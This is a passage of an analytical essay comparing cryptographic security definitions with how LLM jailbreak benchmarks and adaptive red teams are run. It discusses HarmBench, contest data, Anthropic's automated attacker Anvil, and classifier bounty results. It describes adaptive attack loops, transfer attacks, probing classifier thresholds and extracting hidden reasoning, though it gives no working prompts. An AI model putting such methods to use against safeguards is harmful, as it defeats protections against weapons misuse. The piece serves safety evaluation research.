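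Take a function R that meets the standard definition, with keys, inputs and outputs of 128 bits, and let s = R(0). Now define a new function F that differs from R at one point:

- F(s) = k, the secret key
- F(x) = R(x) for every other x

An adaptive attacker asks for F(0) and receives s, then asks for F(s) and receives the key. With the key, the attacker can compute every value of F without further queries. The attack fails only if s is 0, which has negligible probability.

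Here s has the same role as the password in the decryption service with two hidden commands, and a fixed list is just as unlikely to contain it. If the list doesn't contain s, every answer comes from R and looks random, including the answer to 0. So F passes every feasible fixed-list test but fails a test that uses two adaptive queries.

This is possible because the answers are long. Here r is 2¹²⁸, so the covering list has 2¹²⁸ + 1 entries. With yes-or-no answers, three fixed queries would match any two adaptive ones. F is contrived, like the encryption scheme that Bellare and colleagues built to fail. It proves that a clean result from a fixed list can't rule out a two-query break, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

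An engineer might try to repair F by combining it with a second function, so that the attacker never sees s in the clear. Practical ciphers stack many rounds for a similar reason, and many cryptographers believed that such combinations would turn resistance to fixed lists into resistance to adaptive attack. Maurer and Pietrzak proved something close to this for attackers with unlimited computing power and a limited number of queries. If an attacker using any fixed list has an advantage of at most ε against each component, any adaptive attacker has an advantage of at most 2ε(1 + ln(1/ε)) against the combination. For ε of one in a million, that is about 30 in a million. *Equivalence of Uniform Key Agreement and Composition Insecurity* (Cho, Lee and Ostrovsky, 2010) reports that the bound was later improved to 2ε.

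The guarantee doesn't carry over to components that are secure only because attackers lack computing time, as practical ciphers are. *Black-Box Composition Does Not Imply Adaptive Security* (Myers, 2004) gave the first evidence of this. It describes a hypothetical world with an oracle that reveals each challenge only to someone who has answered the previous one. Attackers who must choose all their queries in advance can't make use of the oracle, so the components stay secure against them, but an adaptive attacker can use it to break the combination. Any proof that combining such components always protects against adaptive attackers would therefore need methods that fail in such worlds, and cryptographers have few of those.

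A year later, Pietrzak's *Composition Does Not Imply Adaptive Security* settled the matter under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, against a common belief that he admitted sharing until recently. He built two functions that each resist every feasible fixed list of queries, then ran them side by side and multiplied their outputs. Each function contains an ElGamal key pair. The attacker's first query returns the product of the two public keys. When the attacker submits that product, each function encrypts a fixed value under the other's key. The third query contains the resulting ciphertexts, and each function uses its private key to check that the sender has seen the earlier answers. Both then output their keys. An attacker who wrote the list in advance would have to guess the ciphertexts.

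So two components can each pass every feasible fixed-list test, yet three adaptive queries can break their combination. Cho and colleagues show that side-by-side combinations can fail this way if and only if two strangers can agree on a secret key over a public channel using messages that look random. They had claimed the same for functions applied one after the other, but retracted that part in 2024 after a reader found an error.

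A successful repair stops the attacker from choosing which input the function receives. Berman and Haitner (2012), in *From Non-Adaptive to Adaptive Pseudorandom Functions*, first pass each input through a secret random hash, which sends it to one of T possible values, and then apply the function. An attacker who learns s can no longer submit it to the function, because the hash will send it to another value. Their proof uses both ideas from the earlier examples. Because only T values can reach the inner function, a list of T queries covers anything an adaptive attacker could make it compute. The attacker must instead find two inputs that the hash sends to the same value, and until he does, he learns from each reply only that he has not yet succeeded, as with the password. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since resistance to fixed-list attackers with running time of about T becomes resistance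 to adaptive attackers with running time of about the cube root of T.

### Wearing out a benchmark

Developers also query benchmarks adaptively. They test a model, read the score, change the training and test again. Statisticians have studied the general problem, in which an analyst uses n random samples from a population to estimate a series of averages over that population. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) point out in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that the usual theory assumes the analyst chose all of these averages before drawing the sample.

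Under that assumption, the same samples can be used to answer a very large number of questions accurately. With 1,000 samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true mean by more than 0.1 is at most 2e⁻²⁰, or about one in 240 million. So if a million questions are fixed in advance, there is a more than 99% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the true value. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the general rule that, for k fixed questions and n samples, the largest error grows only like √(log k / n).

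One round of adaptivity can destroy this. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers came from coin tosses, so nobody can really do better than 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees each score. He keeps the sheets that scored above half, reverses every answer on those that scored below, and takes a majority vote on each question to produce a final sheet. The first 1,000 sheets are a fixed list of queries, and only the final one depends on the scores. It will score about 79% on this test and 50% on a new one.

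Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, calculated how many questions a sample can support. The table omits logarithmic factors and holds the permitted error and data complexity fixed.

| Questions | How the analyst gets answers | Number that n samples support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | plain averages | exponential in n |
| Adaptive | plain averages | at most about n |
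| Adaptive | averages with random noise added | about n² |
| Adaptive | a very slow algorithm that coordinates the noise | nearly exponential in n |

Adding noise makes the answers less exact but lets the analyst reuse the sample for more questions, because it hides the details of individual records. The analyst's next question can then depend on what is true of the population, but hardly at all on who happened to be in the sample. Dwork and colleagues take the method from differential privacy, which requires that changing one record barely alters the probability of any answer.

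The slow algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in each record, and this seems unavoidable. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and then *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) together established that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n² adaptive questions. Dwork and colleagues also give an efficient method for questions that come in r rounds. The sample it needs is proportional to r and grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

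These limits concern the worst case. As *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains, a method that works against a hostile analyst will work with any analyst. Most developers aren't trying to fool their own benchmark, but they can overfit to it without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one hidden test set. The organisers then rank the final entries on a second test set that nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals substantial overfitting to the first test set.

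The standard remedy is to use fresh data for each adaptive question, but this uses up a benchmark quickly. To estimate each attack success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 185 random prompts per test under the same bound as before, so 1,000 prompts are enough for five tests.

Adding noise to the scores could let a fixed set of prompts be reused more times, but only if the developer sees nothing except the noisy scores. If the benchmark is public, the developer can read the prompts and train on them. The model may then have a low attack success rate on those prompts but a higher one on new prompts of the same kind, even before any attacker adapts.

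## Fixed benchmark suites and adaptive red teams

A safety benchmark nearly always fixes the harmful requests. It may also fix the wording of the attack, the number of turns per conversation, the number of tries per request and the judge, or leave some of these to whoever runs the test. Whether the test is adaptive depends mainly on whether the attack wording is fixed.

### What a suite fixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of 510 harmful requests, 100 of them reserved for tuning, and its own judge model. It also fixes how much the tested model may write before the judge reads the answer, because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change an attack success rate by up to 30%.

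A test with a fixed number of turns can still be adaptive. In an eight-turn test, for example, a second language model may play the user and write each message after reading the last reply. If the tester instead writes all eight user messages beforehand, the model's replies don't affect what it receives next, so the test isn't adaptive.

The judge does not have to be a language model either. *AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, tests prompt injection on AI agents that handle email, banking and travel bookings. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated bank account or inbox to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. This avoids most of the judging errors described earlier, but it works only when a successful attack leaves a trace that code can check. It is much harder to write code that checks whether a paragraph of chemistry would really help someone.

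### From plain requests to live contests

The simplest suites consist of harmful requests in plain form, as someone with no particular skill would write them. The results show whether the model refuses when nobody is trying to trick it.

Other suites replay known attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar themes and keeps a public archive of prompts that jailbroke particular models. Anyone can run these prompts against a new model, but the model's developer can also read them, and they suit the models that researchers were attacking at the time.

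In the original HarmBench study, Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Some were plain requests or stock jailbreaks, but others were algorithms that run afresh on each model, trying a prompt and revising it based on the result. In terms of the decision trees above, the benchmark fixes the tree and each model's answers determine the path through it, so two models tested with the same algorithm may receive entirely different prompts.

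More recent suites reuse prompts from live contests. Bazinska and colleagues (2025) built the b3 benchmark (*Breaking Agent Backbones*) by selecting strong attacks from a public game in which people attacked simulated AI applications. They send the same attacks to every model they test. The company Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public contests but keeps its test items private.

| Kind of test | Requests | Attack wording | Do queries depend on the tested model's answers? |
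|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | fixed | none | no |
| Replayed known attacks | fixed | fixed | no |
| Attack algorithm run on each model | fixed | written during the test | yes, if the algorithm reads them |
| Prompts saved from a contest | fixed | fixed | no |
| Live red team | often fixed | written during the test | yes |

Prompts from a contest are better than most fixed lists because people improved them by reading real models' replies. But using them on a model released afterwards is still a fixed-list attack, because they were not adapted to that model's replies.

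A benchmark can therefore include adaptive attacks, and several of those in HarmBench are adaptive. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise present AgentDojo as an environment into which researchers can plug new attacks, including adaptive ones, although many published scores come from stock injection texts. Conversely, a team of human experts makes a fixed-list attack if it works through a prepared spreadsheet without changing it.

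An algorithm that uses a model's replies to revise its prompts can still be a poor adaptive attacker. HarmBench's algorithms respond to each model's answers only in the ways their designers thought of in 2024. If a developer adds a new kind of filter, a person may notice and change approach, while the algorithm keeps revising prompts as before.

### Two current scoreboards

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how new models perform on 17 benchmarks that the company's researchers write and run. By early December 2026 it held reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. They include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, cover 54 models, and report the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

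| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On the chemical test, attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as against GPT-6.2 Astra. The origin of the attacks could affect this ranking, because a prompt that people developed against one company's older models may work better against that company's next model than against a rival's.

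One of the contests that supply the attacks ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. In it, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a break rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with a break rate of 0.3%.

Live attackers may still do better than a fixed suite even though the contest's 2.8% rate is close to the tracker's scores. The contest counts every message as an attempt, including those that people sent only to see how the model would react, so a persistent attacker can have a low rate and still succeed at every request. If participants had spread their messages evenly, each model would have received about 219,000, and the hardest one to break, with a rate of 0.3%, would have been broken roughly 650 times.

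The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

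A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. To prevent this, the index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which the model answers harmless ones of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. The index therefore can't be converted into an attack success rate. If the refusal rate counted double in the average, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused every harmful request and answered only 70% of harmless ones would also score 90, even though attacks would succeed only against the first model.

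The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so any safeguards built into those services are part of the test. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It chose these setups because they match how a motivated person could use each model, which seems right, since someone who has downloaded a model can leave the classifiers off. Because the proprietary models may have safeguards that the open ones lack, a gap between the two doesn't show that the proprietary model itself is better at refusing. The firm calls this version a starting point and plans to use more sophisticated attacks in later ones.

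### The case for fixed suites

The makers of these suites mostly want to compare systems, which is hard to do when the attackers change. When Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench, they complained that researchers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways. Many studies also couldn't be repeated, because researchers withheld their prompts, used private code or attacked commercial models that had since changed. Using the same requests and the same judge solves much of this, and an archive of the exact prompts lets others check surprising results.

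Fixed prompts also help catch regressions, where a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 500 prompts and the new one on 30. If the developer had used a fresh random set of prompts for each version, this would be weak evidence of a regression, because two equally safe versions would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. With the same 500 prompts for both, the developer can see which results changed. Perhaps the new version fails on 12 prompts that the old one handled well and handles two that the old one failed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the developer has good reason to look into those 12 prompts.

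A red team can't easily measure how a model changes over time. If the team's success rate falls from one month to the next, the model may have improved, or the best tester may have been absent.

Developers can reuse a suite in this way only if they watch for the overfitting described above. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an AI agent retrain a small model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions without limit, but it could not access another 337 until it had committed to a final version. Gray Swan keeps its items private for a related reason, so that they don't end up in training data.

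### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks of very different kinds as a single loop, which they used to break defences that had looked strong against fixed prompts. It has four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score them by what the target returns.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, and go round again.

Without the update, the loop only runs a fixed list of prompts and ranks them at the end. If every failed prompt gets the same score, as in the password example, the scores can't guide the update.

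The versions of the loop differ mainly in the feedback they need. Gradient methods need the most, because they require access to the model's weights. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a chosen output, and use this to choose edits. The main complication is that tokens (words or pieces of words) can't change by small amounts, so the method has to keep returning to real tokens and checking the result.

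An attacker can target a deployed model by running a gradient method on an open-weight model and sending the finished prompt to the deployed one, hoping that the two share a weakness. The attack adapts to the open-weight model but not to the deployed model, which receives a fixed prompt, as it would from a prewritten list.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker trains a second language model to write prompts and rewards it according to the scores. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights, since a judge can score the target's replies. But training takes many attempts, and their scores must vary, because the second model can't learn which prompts work better if every attempt fails equally badly.

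Search methods use a language model, without training it further, to rewrite the most promising prompts found so far, and keep the versions that score higher. This can work on a service that returns only text, provided the judge can tell a near miss from a flat refusal. If the service also returns numerical scores for possible next tokens, the attacker can detect progress before the wording of the reply changes.

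Human red-teamers need only the model's replies. They can use clues that no scoring rule covers, such as which part of a request a refusal mentions, or whether a message seems to come from the model or from a filter. They are slow, though, and a defender who hires them for two weeks learns only what those people could find in that time.

### Anvil

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to rely mostly on people for red-teaming, through contractors and bug bounties that pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they report. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build, by January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. It met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system it has since named Anvil.

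Anthropic compared Anvil with human submissions on eight questions from bounties it ran between April and September, testing each question against three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological-weapons misuse. Anvil beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had lasted weeks to months.

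智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's technical post, describes Anvil, a system that runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel against the target. Researchers can give it some general starting strategies, and each session then changes its requests in response to the replies. In the cybersecurity tests, more than 84% of sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the boundary of what the classifier would let through. This resembles a search for a threshold much more than blind guessing, and suggests that the classifier's reactions revealed useful information.

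In the biology tests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average than the human ones at the same number of requests, so its lead did not come only from sending more requests. When Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared on both sides, 18 only among the human attacks and six only among Anvil's. Anvil got the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, so it seems to have won more by using familiar strategies well than by inventing new ones.

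The cybersecurity results depend heavily on what counts as a success. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 task and model combinations and reported breaking 11. Anthropic found that in nine of those, the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run part of the attack. Its rule was that the protected model must do all the work, so it counted only two. Anvil broke all 24 under the same rule, with its first successes coming within half an hour to three and a half hours. Two may be the better measure of the safeguard, but 11 may be the more realistic figure for the experts, since an attacker wouldn't care which model wrote which part.

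Anvil may also have had better feedback than the experts. With a similar budget, it succeeded on 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system succeeded on 75. 智东西 reports that the older system lacked tools for exploring complex strategies and probing the classifier's scores. An outsider normally sees only whether a request was blocked. If Anvil could read the scores, part of its advantage came from information that a real attacker wouldn't have.

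Claude models reason through problems in text that users aren't meant to see in full, and Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from extracting it. Anvil found its first substantial leak of this text after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or about 235 times as many.

The ratio is very uncertain because it compares only two first successes. If every request had the same small chance of success, whoever sent it, the experts would need at least 235 times as many requests as Anvil in about one comparison in 236, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But if each side had its own constant chance per request, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those chances would run from about 6 to about 9,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because requests in an adaptive attack aren't independent. Firmer evidence is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target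 tasks within the number of requests the experts needed to find their first leak. The worst leaks on each side were about equally serious.

None of these comparisons measures the gain from adaptivity, because the human testers were adapting too. Anthropic's tests of successive versions of the reasoning classifier come closer, because they include both replayed and fresh attacks. The share of replayed attacks that got past the classifier fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Over successive versions, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Claude Fable 5.1. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the replay test made the problem look almost solved, while an attacker who could adapt needed about three times as many requests as before.

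Anthropic also tracked attempts to extract reasoning in real API traffic. Their success rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. The company made other improvements in the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to the classifier alone. However, the Fable 5.1 result is evidence against using Anvil's success to predict how real attackers will do, since none of them succeeded even though Anvil still could. Making an attack three times as laborious may be enough to stop most of them.

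Those people also couldn't have had an ordinary Claude model run the attack for them. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% at the first request. An attacker with an unguarded model of similar ability wouldn't have this problem. Anvil's success rate generally rises with the ability of the model that powers it, so its results will soon be out of date.

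### What system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. The cards of late 2026 combine several kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers single requests, multi-turn conversations, agentic tasks and prompt injection. The card for Anthropic's November models, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has separate sections on harmlessness, agentic safety and prompt injection.

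Much of this testing works as a regression test. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In multi-turn conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Developers can act on such findings, which would be hard to get from a red team that tried something different each time.

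The cards also differ in which safeguards were switched on. Anthropic ran its agentic tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra protections it uses in production, and in those tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. OpenAI left the classifiers out of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra.

Developers of the filters tend to report how long people searched for jailbreaks and what they found. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that could reliably extract detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If testers find such jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, finding none in 1,700 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of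 about one every 570 hours. This bound applies to testers of the same skill using the same methods, and a system like Anvil changes both.

In its system card for Opus 5.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that such searches have found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Many less severe jailbreaks could still exist. Two outside expert teams had failed to find a universal jailbreak on either model in more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests, yet Anvil extracted hidden reasoning from both. How reassuring Anthropic's finding is depends on the threshold for "critical", and Anthropic acknowledges, in proposing its own scale, that developers and governments have no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity.

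## How far the encryption definitions carry over to language models

Anthropic's red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works across a whole set of harmful requests. A lunchtime attacker has a similar goal. He wants to leave with something that will decrypt any message that arrives later. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the first version of Anthropic's filters, that a universal jailbreak in effect turns a model into one without safeguards. That is about as close as an attacker on a language model can get to stealing a private key, which security against lunchtime attacks (CCA1) rules out.

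Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two kinds of chosen-ciphertext attack with kinds of red-teaming, so the comparison below is an analysis, not an established result. The nearest work is *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), which defines security for AI systems through a game. The attacker may question the finished model, then submits a final prompt and wins if the output breaks the rules for acceptable output. Because he chooses that prompt himself, he receives no challenge, and there is no point at which his questions could be cut off. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, borrows a different idea from cryptography. It compares a real agent with an imaginary one that never receives the attacker's instructions, and measures how much more often the real one misbehaves.

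### Matching the parts

Most parts of the encryption game have a rough counterpart in red-teaming.

| | Encryption | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | decrypts the ciphertexts it receives | answers or refuses the inputs it receives |
| Challenge | a ciphertext of one of two messages | a harmful request |
| Forbidden query | the challenge ciphertext itself | an input that already contains the answer |
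| Winning condition | telling which message it is, more often than chance | an answer that the judge accepts as fulfilling the request |
| Budget | any feasible number of queries | a set number of queries, hours or dollars |

The forbidden query needs the most adjustment. Submitting the challenge ciphertext for decryption would trivially break any encryption scheme, but an attacker on a language model may send the harmful request itself, since the model is supposed to refuse it. The attack becomes trivial when the attacker supplies the answer. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness. Villa and colleagues also exclude trivial wins from their game. An attacker who has tampered with the training data so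 that the model learns that elephants can fly gets no credit for extracting that claim.

As in Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker needs little information from the oracle. The UK AI Security Institute found that learning only whether each query was blocked was enough to defeat deployed classifiers.

The three attacks can then be matched by what the attacker knew when he wrote his queries:

- A benchmark that replays saved prompts is a fixed-list attack.
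- Someone who develops a strategy with access to the model, and then uses it once on each of several requests he hasn't seen before, is making a lunchtime attack.
- Someone who keeps revising his prompts for the very request he wants answered is making a fully adaptive attack (CCA2).

The second match is only approximate. In encryption, a lunchtime attacker makes no more queries after the challenge appears, because he already has the ciphertext and can work on it offline. An attacker who wants a language model's answer has to send at least one more query, so a lunchtime test for models must allow one query per request.

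The encryption and language-model definitions of a lunchtime attack can classify the same attack differently. The attack on ElGamal that doubles the second part of the ciphertext is a recipe that anyone could write down in advance and apply once to any challenge. Cryptographers count it as a CCA2 attack because it uses the oracle after the challenge, but by the rule for language models it would be a lunchtime attack. Under both definitions, a lunchtime attacker must finish working out his method before he sees his target.

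Many jailbreaks are ready-made recipes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 from bug bounties, government red teams and academic papers. A tester can apply any of them to a new request by filling in a template and, in 19 cases, also using a cipher.

### Anthropic's classifier exercises

The bounty for breaking the first version of the classifiers came close to a lunchtime test. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got all ten answered. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants failed to find such a strategy. But the prototype was far too strict to release because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

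In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a later version for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight questions, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* adds results for four designs, again with eight questions each.

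| System | Red-teaming effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demo, February 2025 | about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| One filter that checks each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 0 in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
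| Production version, January 2026 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the separate filters. At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the production version would turn up 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. Anthropic also counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which answer more than five of the eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these against the separate filters and one against the production version, where the earlier rate would have given 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. These figures are only a rough check, because they assume that discoveries arrive independently at a steady rate, and because Anthropic changed some questions and the payments between the two exercises.

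The participants had the questions from the start and could try out prompts on them, so none of this was quite a lunchtime test. They were making fully adaptive attacks under an extra rule that one strategy had to work for every question. The rule limits how far an attacker can tailor prompts, but someone has to decide whether a changed strategy still counts as the same one. Anthropic called the jailbreak borderline for one of the four people who finished the public demo, because that person had to feed in parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions.

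Withholding the scored questions would turn the exercise into a lunchtime test. Participants would practise on one set of questions, submit a finished strategy and lose their access. The organisers would then apply the strategy once to each question in a new set from the same field. They would not have to judge whether the strategy was universal, because one full of special cases for the practice questions would fail on the new ones. For its last two exercises, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave out the old ones for practice, along with their marking schemes. This came closer to a lunchtime test, but the general protocol was still to give participants the scored questions.

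Knowing the questions makes the attacker's job easier, so if skilled people can't find a universal jailbreak even then, they would probably do no better in a true lunchtime test. The exercises are much less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one answer, because he can tailor everything to it. In the first bounty, no report answered all ten questions, but at least four answered even the hardest in enough detail to pass, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had reworded the questions to seem harmless or scored points through length alone.

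Participants also had feedback that a real attacker would lack. In the bounty, they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. In the demo, they saw an automatic grader's results immediately, so the grader was in effect a second oracle. A real attacker who couldn't assess the chemistry would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

### Four hard cases

A prompt refined on one model and then sent to another is a fixed-list attack on the second model, like the transferred gradient attacks mentioned earlier. Every definition of secure encryption allows this kind of practice, because the attacker knows the algorithm and can generate his own keys and decrypt with them as often as he likes. The practice helps him little, because one randomly chosen key reveals nothing about another.

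Language models have more in common with each other than random keys do. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques into complete attacks, excluding any method that searches against the live target. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. In July 2026, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, as were 385 of 500 combinations that experts put together without tuning them to a particular model. Neither set contained a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets are fixed lists, but an attack on the experts' list was about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok 4.5, so a low score may simply reflect a poor list, as with Ada's questions.

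A patch between the practice and the attack makes the classification harder. In the encryption game, the key never changes. If Bob replaced it between the practice and the attack, the attacker's notes would be useless unless they described a flaw in the scheme itself. A patched model, by contrast, keeps some of its old weaknesses and loses others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert combinations that were universal in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about level or rose. Timm and colleagues expect well-known prompts to stop working once providers patch against them, but find that the underlying mechanisms carry over to new wording.

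Whether an attack developed before a patch and used after it is a lunchtime attack depends on what counts as the target. It is a lunchtime attack on the service, because the attacker learned from the service, but it is a fixed list for the new version. The second description is more useful for comparing benchmark scores, since each score belongs to one version. Testers can't always apply it, because providers often update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues complain.

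Sending the same prompt a hundred times is a fixed-query attack whose list has a hundred identical entries. Repetition can help the attacker because a language model's answers vary at random, whereas an ordinary decryption oracle gives the same answer every time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in plain form to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model. With one answer per request, they recorded no successes. With a hundred answers per request, a judge that looked only for refusal phrases recorded a success on every request, and a stricter judge did so on half of them.

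If every attempt had the same chance of success, the stricter judge's result would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. A test with one attempt at each of the 50 requests would then miss the problem about 71% of the time. The true rate may be lower, since some outputs were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

For long conversations, Timm and colleagues use follow-up messages that ask the model to expand on its last answer or to refute its own hesitation. They count these messages as static because the wording stays the same whatever the model has written, which agrees with the definition of a fixed-list attack. But the model receives each new message together with its own earlier replies, so two runs of the same script can go very differently. A decryption oracle, by contrast, has no memory of earlier queries. It seems best to treat the whole scripted conversation as one entry on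 the list.

If the attacker instead adapts each message to the last reply, he is in the lunchtime phase while he practices on other requests, and the attack becomes fully adaptive once the conversation is about the request he wants answered. The same distinction applies to automated attackers. Anthropic's Anvil makes a fully adaptive attack when it reacts to replies about the target request, even if its designers finished the program months earlier.

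### Where the match fails

The only secret in an encryption scheme is the private key. Everything else can be public, a longer key makes attacks harder, and Bob can replace a stolen key in seconds. Language models have no equivalent of this key. A safeguard protects a way of behaving that is spread over billions of learned parameters, and a developer can't restore it by drawing a new random number. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust, but this is a trend in their measurements, and no proof relates a classifier's size to the effort an attack requires.

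A break also means something different in the two fields. An encryption scheme is broken if an attacker can tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "nay" slightly more often than chance, whereas a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's exercises had to get passing answers to every question. A system with no known universal jailbreak can therefore still leak enough to count as broken by a cryptographer's standard.

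Because success comes in degrees, the result also depends on what the organisers count as success. In the first bounty, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five. A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two attacks that cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that this isn't true of every jailbreak.

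In the encryption game, the challenger knows how the coin landed, so nobody can dispute who won. For language models, Villa and colleagues need a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and they state that no program can implement it. Red teams use a judge instead. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could install the same judge as an output filter. The system would then get a perfect safety score by definition, even if it gave harmful answers that the judge failed to recognise.

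The baseline to subtract from the attacker's success rate is also less obvious for language models. In the encryption game, it is one half, the success rate of a blind guess. Villa and colleagues instead subtract the rate at which the system misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. If a model gives unacceptable answers 3% of the time without an attack and an attacker raises this to 10%, the attacker's advantage is seven percentage points. In *AgentSecBench*, the imaginary agent never produces the forbidden output, so the baseline is zero and the advantage equals the attack success rate.

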